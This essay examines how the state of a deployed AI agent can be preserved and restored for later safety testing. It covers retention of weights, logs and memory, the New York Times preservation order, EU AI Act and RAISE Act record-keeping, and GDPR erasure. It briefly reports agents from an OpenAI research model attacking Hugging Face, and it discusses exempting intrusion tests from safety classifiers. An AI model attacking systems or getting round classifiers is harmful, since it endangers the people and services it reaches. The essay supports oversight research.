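This could distort September's intrusion test. Suppose the March model is still available, but Anthropic has made its classifiers stricter over the summer. The new classifiers might block an exercise that the agent could have completed in March, and the testers would record a failure. The testers would need an exemption from the classifiers to measure what the model could do, and the March classifiers to find out what a user could have got the agent to do in March.

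Providers can also remove old settings. A version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. To reproduce an older agent's temperature, testers would have to use an earlier version of the API with a model that still accepts the setting.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, as of June 2026, describes a "system fingerprint" that identifies the serving setup. It comes with responses from the Chat Completions API so that customers can tell when OpenAI has changed a model's configuration. Customers can't use it to find out what changed or to return to the old setup. OpenAI warns that outputs can occasionally differ even when the fingerprint and all the settings match.

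Fingerprints can vary even without an update. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, of which three returned the same fingerprint and one returned a different one. Different servers may have been running different setups at the same time. The test was tiny and the model is old, but the result suggests logging the fingerprint of every response rather than one a day. The company's reference tasks would be a better check on whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

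### Split custody

The developer of a rented agent is usually responsible for the weights and the serving software, while the customer is responsible for the scaffold, the tools and often the memory. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, leaves storage entirely to the customer. A cloud host may also hold part of the agent's state. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, any logs that the 30-day rule requires stay with Amazon. AWS lets customers choose whether Amazon may review their content and whether it may share that content with the model's developer.

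The table gives the position in November 2026 unless it states another date.

| Component | Holder | Period | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired Claude weights | Anthropic | At least the company's lifetime (promise of November 2025) | No, unless Anthropic makes an exception |
| Retired OpenAI weights | OpenAI, if it keeps them | Not disclosed | In some cases, through dedicated capacity |
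| Models fine-tuned at OpenAI | OpenAI | Job data until the customer deletes it; fate of the weights after the base model's shutdown not disclosed | The customer can, until the base model shuts down |
| API prompts and outputs | Developer or cloud host; customer if it logs them | Usually up to 30 days at the developer; customer's choice | Not runnable, but the customer can share its logs |
| Managed-agent transcripts | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them | Not runnable, but the customer can share them |
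| Memory store | Customer or a hosted service | Customer's choice; hosted services have their own rules for old versions | Only with a model that can use it |
| System prompt and scaffold | Customer | Customer's choice | Yes, if the customer shares them and the model is available |
| Router, safety classifiers and serving software | Developer | Not disclosed | No |
| Outside tools and their data | Each tool's operator | Varies | Only with the operator's help, or in imitation |

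Suppose the invented company had rented Claude Opus 4 instead of running its own model. In September, the company would have the agent's 20,000 notes and its code, and Anthropic would have the weights, so neither could rebuild the agent alone.

The company and Anthropic could cooperate in two ways. The company could send its scaffold and notes to Anthropic, which would run the test. Anthropic could then switch off its classifiers, but it would also receive the suppliers' private data. Or Anthropic could reopen the model to the company or an independent tester for a week. This seems better because the data would stay where it was, and a week of access should cost far less than keeping the model available permanently. Anthropic would still have to approve an intrusion test and exempt it from the classifiers. The company would be wise to negotiate this access in its original contract, since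 it will have little to bargain with after the model retires.

### What customers keep

A developer's promise to preserve weights is of limited use if its customers throw away everything else. How much customers keep is hard to measure, and the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reported in June 2026 on a survey of 450 senior IT leaders by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Half of the organisations discarded or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Two-thirds said their approach to logging cost more than it was worth.

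The 86% figure applies to only half of the companies. If the other half kept everything, and both halves produced equal amounts, companies would discard 43% of all logs. Dynatrace also benefits if companies think they need better logging tools. And the survey covered ordinary software logs, many of them repetitive, so it doesn't show how many companies save an agent's prompts, notes or code. Still, given the survey, it's risky to assume that a customer has a complete record when the developer has deleted its own.

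Customers' own records became more important when OpenAI decided to close a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. It set the closing date as 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. This could improve record-keeping, since programmers usually keep old versions of code, but a company that copied only its current prompt might have lost earlier ones. OpenAI set the same closing date for its evaluations dashboard, so a company that kept the results of its reference tasks there needed to export them.

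### Not retained or not disclosed

If Anthropic promises to delete a prompt within 30 days and none of the policy's exceptions applies, testers should assume that Anthropic's copy is gone after that. They should not assume the same about OpenAI's retired weights, because OpenAI has not said what happens to them and may well have every model it ever released. OpenAI apparently kept the weights of the research model from the Hugging Face incident but let nobody use them.

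Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether OpenAI keeps all its retired models, whether either developer saves old classifiers and serving software, or whether a preserved model still runs. They have to trust that Anthropic still has intact weights for a model it retired in 2024. To reduce this uncertainty without releasing anything dangerous, a developer could publish a hash of each model's weights at release, then occasionally load the old files in front of an independent auditor, check the hashes and rerun a few of the original tests.

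### The preservation order in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

Courts can override a deletion policy. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles to train language models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". According to OpenAI, the publishers' demand covered chats that users had deleted and API content that OpenAI would normally remove within 30 days.

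The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Teams accounts, and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement, according to an OpenAI list that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced on his blog. ChatGPT Edu accounts were exempt, and Judge Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise accounts were also exempt. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

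OpenAI objected on 3 June, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence in the record justified such a broad demand. The company had a point, since most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute and many had chosen to delete their chats. OpenAI limited the harm by putting the data in a separate system open only to a small, audited legal and security team, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports.

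OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. Judge Wang confirmed this in an October order, which let OpenAI return to its normal deletion schedule. The publishers could still seek evidence in the data OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

A separate dispute followed when the publishers wanted to examine 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024. These conversations all predate the preservation order, so OpenAI had evidently kept a great many conversations without being ordered to.

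The case shows that a developer can stop deleting logs when told to, even for a huge number of users. An investigator worried about one agent could ask for much less, such as that agent's prompts and outputs from then on. But the request has to arrive before the logs' normal deletion date. An order issued in September could not recover an API log from 1 March that OpenAI had deleted in April. The investigator would also have to ask for the weights, notes and scaffold, because an order to preserve output logs doesn't cover them.

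Broad orders can also backfire. Willison predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention promises the order didn't affect. TechRepublic described organisations rushing to adopt zero data retention agreements, which would leave less text for any later investigation. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris sees an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate, privacy-protecting ways of sharing data. For a deployed agent, that could mean preserving one customer's records and saved state, with the customer's knowledge, until the investigation ends.

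## What the law requires to be kept: the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

A preservation order covers one dispute, but a statute can require companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act both do this to some extent, though neither appears to require anyone to keep a runnable copy of an adapted instance.

### Logs of high-risk systems

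Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products such as machinery or toys. Others perform a task listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or assessing asylum claims. Paying invoices is not on the list, so the invented company's agent would probably not be subject to any of these duties. To show how much the Act could require, we will assume that the company also uses the agent to screen job applicants.

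According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, where those events are relevant to spotting risks or major changes, or to monitoring the system in use. The rule doesn't mention prompts, outputs, notes or weights. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the people who checked the result, and the input that led to a match, but the list doesn't cover inputs that produced no match.

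In practice, companies tend to log more than that. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes typical logs as containing inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI systems over who is responsible for what. It proposes a minimum record of their interactions, which would help explain an accident but not restart the agent.

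The Act requires providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole text. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The invented company is both, since it built the agent for its own use. A deployer must keep its logs for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which could make it longer, and data protection law can shorten it, but the Act gives no other figure.

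The six months for the 1 March log end on 1 September, so if the testers asked for it in mid-September, the company might already have lawfully deleted it.

### Ten years of documents

The provider must also write technical documentation before the system goes into service, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities until ten years after the system enters service. This documentation would be useful to the September testers because it includes the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the versions of relevant software, the intended hardware, the training methods, dated and signed test reports, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

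But an adapter can't be restored from a description of it, and the change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend have the same limitation. The ten-year retention period also starts when the system enters service, not when each version is made. If a company is still retraining the same system in its ninth year, it might have to keep the documents about that year's versions for only one more year.

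The Act's rules for systems that keep learning mainly address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. Providers can describe planned changes in advance, and a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the invented company's documents had explained from the start that it would retrain the adapter every week, the retraining would probably not count as a substantial modification, even after 26 versions. The Act mentions backups only as one optional way to make a system robust against faults.

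### Powers to inspect and preserve

The provisions that come closest to requiring a runnable copy are about access. Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks compliance. This body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, if every other reasonable check has proved insufficient. National authorities can examine the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. But inspectors can only examine what still exists, and these powers don't require the company to keep the March adapter.

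The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, to order a company to give it access to an AI system and to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Weights and memory stores could plausibly count as data, so the Office might be able to order a company to preserve an agent's whole state. A company that disobeys can be fined.

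The Office's power covers only systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If the invented company built its agent on someone else's base model, the Office could not use this power against it. Like the New York Times order, the power can't bring back deleted data.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's internal research model, which ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, might therefore fall outside the logging rules even if those rules were already in force.

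### The delay to December 2027

They are not in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk duties only days before most of them were due to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates for the logging rule:

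| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems doing a listed job, such as screening applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) explains that compliance was more burdensome than lawmakers had expected because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

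So these rules didn't require the company to log anything on 1 March 2026, and the first 1 March on which they could is in 2028. Even then, the company might be exempt, because the rules cover a system already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether a weekly adapter update would count as a significant change. If it doesn't, an agent that a private company started using in 2025 could keep learning for years without ever coming under the logging rule. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

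### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind most agents, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models released before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must document the model's architecture, number of parameters, training and evaluation results, but the Act doesn't require them to keep the parameters themselves. A developer based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documents for ten years after the model's release.

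The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to keep descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release, and to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

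The chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The retention commitments cover documents, so a signatory that deleted an old checkpoint but kept a thorough account of its evaluation would probably be complying. The purpose of the reproducibility requirement arguably implies keeping the model as well, since nobody can reproduce a result without it.

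Under the chapter, a developer accounts for later changes mainly by updating a report it sends to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This approach suits occasional large releases better than a model like Composer, which can change every five hours. Each version may differ too little from the last to prompt an update, even if the model's abilities have changed a lot over six months.

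### The testing records that New York dropped

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to record their safety tests and results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure. They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

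Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on published safety frameworks, reports about new models, and prompt notice of serious incidents. The duty to keep records that allow tests to be repeated appears to have been dropped. SB 53 has no such duty. Its main retention rule is much weaker, requiring a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers should check New York's enacted text before deciding what to archive, because the earlier 2025 version is still widely available.

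### Repeating a test and restoring its subject

The loss of that duty matters, though the duty would not have preserved any agents. For example, if testers had given the March agent a hundred intrusion exercises and it had passed 12, the 2025 bill would have required a frontier developer to keep details of the exercises, the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. An outside tester could then have followed the same procedure in September with the current agent, which might have passed 31.

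The new result describes the September agent, so it doesn't show whether 12 was a fair score in March. A broken tool, for example, may have made the March agent fail exercises that it could otherwise have passed. If someone saved that agent, the tester could restore it, rerun the exercises to see whether the score was again close to 12, then fix the tool and run them once more.

Having a snapshot but no record of the original test procedure is less serious than the reverse. Someone could still run a new test, although comparing its result with the old one would be difficult. Keeping both is best, and the test records are much smaller than the snapshots.

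### What would have to exist in September

The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules applied to the company's agent throughout, because it also screened job applicants.

| Part of the 1 March state | What the company would have to hold in mid-September |
|---|---|
| Base weights | A description of the model and how the company used it |
| That week's adapter | A description of the training method and of relevant changes |
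| 20,000 notes | Nothing specific |
| System prompt and scaffold | A description of the design, with software versions |
| Tools | A description of how the agent interacts with them, with relevant versions |
| Files and running processes | Nothing specific |
| Hardware | A description of what the system should run on |
| Log of that day's events | Possibly nothing, since six months have passed |
| Earlier test results | Signed reports and test logs |

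An engineer could use these records to describe fairly well how the company built its agent, but not to start the agent. The company would not have to keep these records if the agent only paid invoices.

The RAISE Act wouldn't add anything to the table, because the company doesn't develop frontier models. If the company rented its model instead, the model's developer might have duties under the act, but those would cover the developer's own model and safety practices, not a customer's notes or scaffold.

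### Erasure requests

European data protection law, by contrast, often requires organisations to delete data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask it to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. The AI Act leaves these rules in force.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for data that an organisation must keep under another law. A company could use this exception to justify keeping the six months of logs that the AI Act requires, but not a memory store or an adapter, because the Act doesn't require it to keep either. To keep those, it would have to argue that its own interest in later safety tests outweighs the interests of the people in the data, or that it needs the data for a legal claim. A clear legal duty to keep snapshots of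 some high-risk agents would give it a stronger legal basis for keeping them.

Suppose a freelance designer has invoiced the invented company since the autumn, and her name or bank details appear in 40 of the agent's 20,000 notes. In May, she asks the company to erase her data. Tax rules probably require it to keep the invoices, but that doesn't justify keeping the agent's remarks about her. Deleting the 40 notes from the live store is easy, but the company also has well over a hundred nightly copies that contain some of them, along with logs and machine snapshots. A script can remove the notes from the nightly copies, though each altered copy will need a new hash.

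The adapter is harder to deal with because the company trained it on the agent's work, including her invoices, and can't find and delete the part of the weights that her data influenced. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether her request covers the adapter would depend on how easily someone could extract her details from it. If the request does cover it, the company might have to delete the adapter or retrain it without her data, and the retrained adapter would have different weights from the one that ran in March.

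The AI Act lets companies reuse personal data to develop certain public-interest systems in a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that an authority supervises. Afterwards, they must delete the personal data but keep a detailed description of the training and testing, along with the results. This is a reasonable compromise for privacy, but while it preserves records for reassessment, deleting the data may destroy part of the system's state.

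### Three ways to limit the data

Companies can respond to the conflict by deleting data early, removing the personal parts, or restricting access to it. Each choice affects a restored agent differently.

The simplest policy is to delete everything after 30 days unless an incident occurs. If someone notices a problem on day 20, the company can freeze the agent's state and restore it in full. After day 30, there is nothing to restore. This policy works for visible accidents, but nobody noticed anything wrong with the agent in March. The company could keep a random sample of saved states for longer, provided it could justify holding the personal data in them.

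Redaction allows longer storage but changes the agent. Suppose one of the notes reads "Maria in accounts resets passwords by phone without checking who is calling." The note contains personal data, and it would also be useful to an intruder. If the company deletes it, the restored agent may fail an exercise that the March agent could have passed. Changing "Maria" to "Employee 14" keeps the description of the weakness, but the imitation phone directory in the exercise must then list an Employee 14 too. Every note, message and file must also use the same replacement name, or the agent won't be able to connect them.

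Even careful redaction has side effects. A search based on embeddings may rank the edited notes differently, and a strict replay will reject the edited prompts. Replacing names may not make the data anonymous either, since a job title or an unusual invoice can still identify someone. While the company still has the original notes, it could measure part of the effect of redaction by running the same reference tasks on a redacted and an unredacted fork in March. If the scores match, testers can trust the redacted copy more in September.

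Restricting access harms fidelity least, because the restored agent would have its real notes in their original form. The company encrypts the full snapshot, requires two people to approve its use, and has outside testers submit exercises and receive only scores. OpenAI also restricted access to the chats it preserved for the New York Times case. But encrypted data that a company can unlock is still personal data, so the designer's request would still apply, and the company would still need a reason to keep the snapshot until September.

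A company could combine these methods according to how much personal data each part contains. Prompts, scaffold code, tool versions and test procedures usually contain little, so it could keep them for years. It could keep the full memory store and adapter under restricted access for perhaps a year, then keep only a redacted copy of the notes. If it erases anything during that year, it should record the date and the number of notes removed, so testers know how much the restored agent differs from the one that ran in March.
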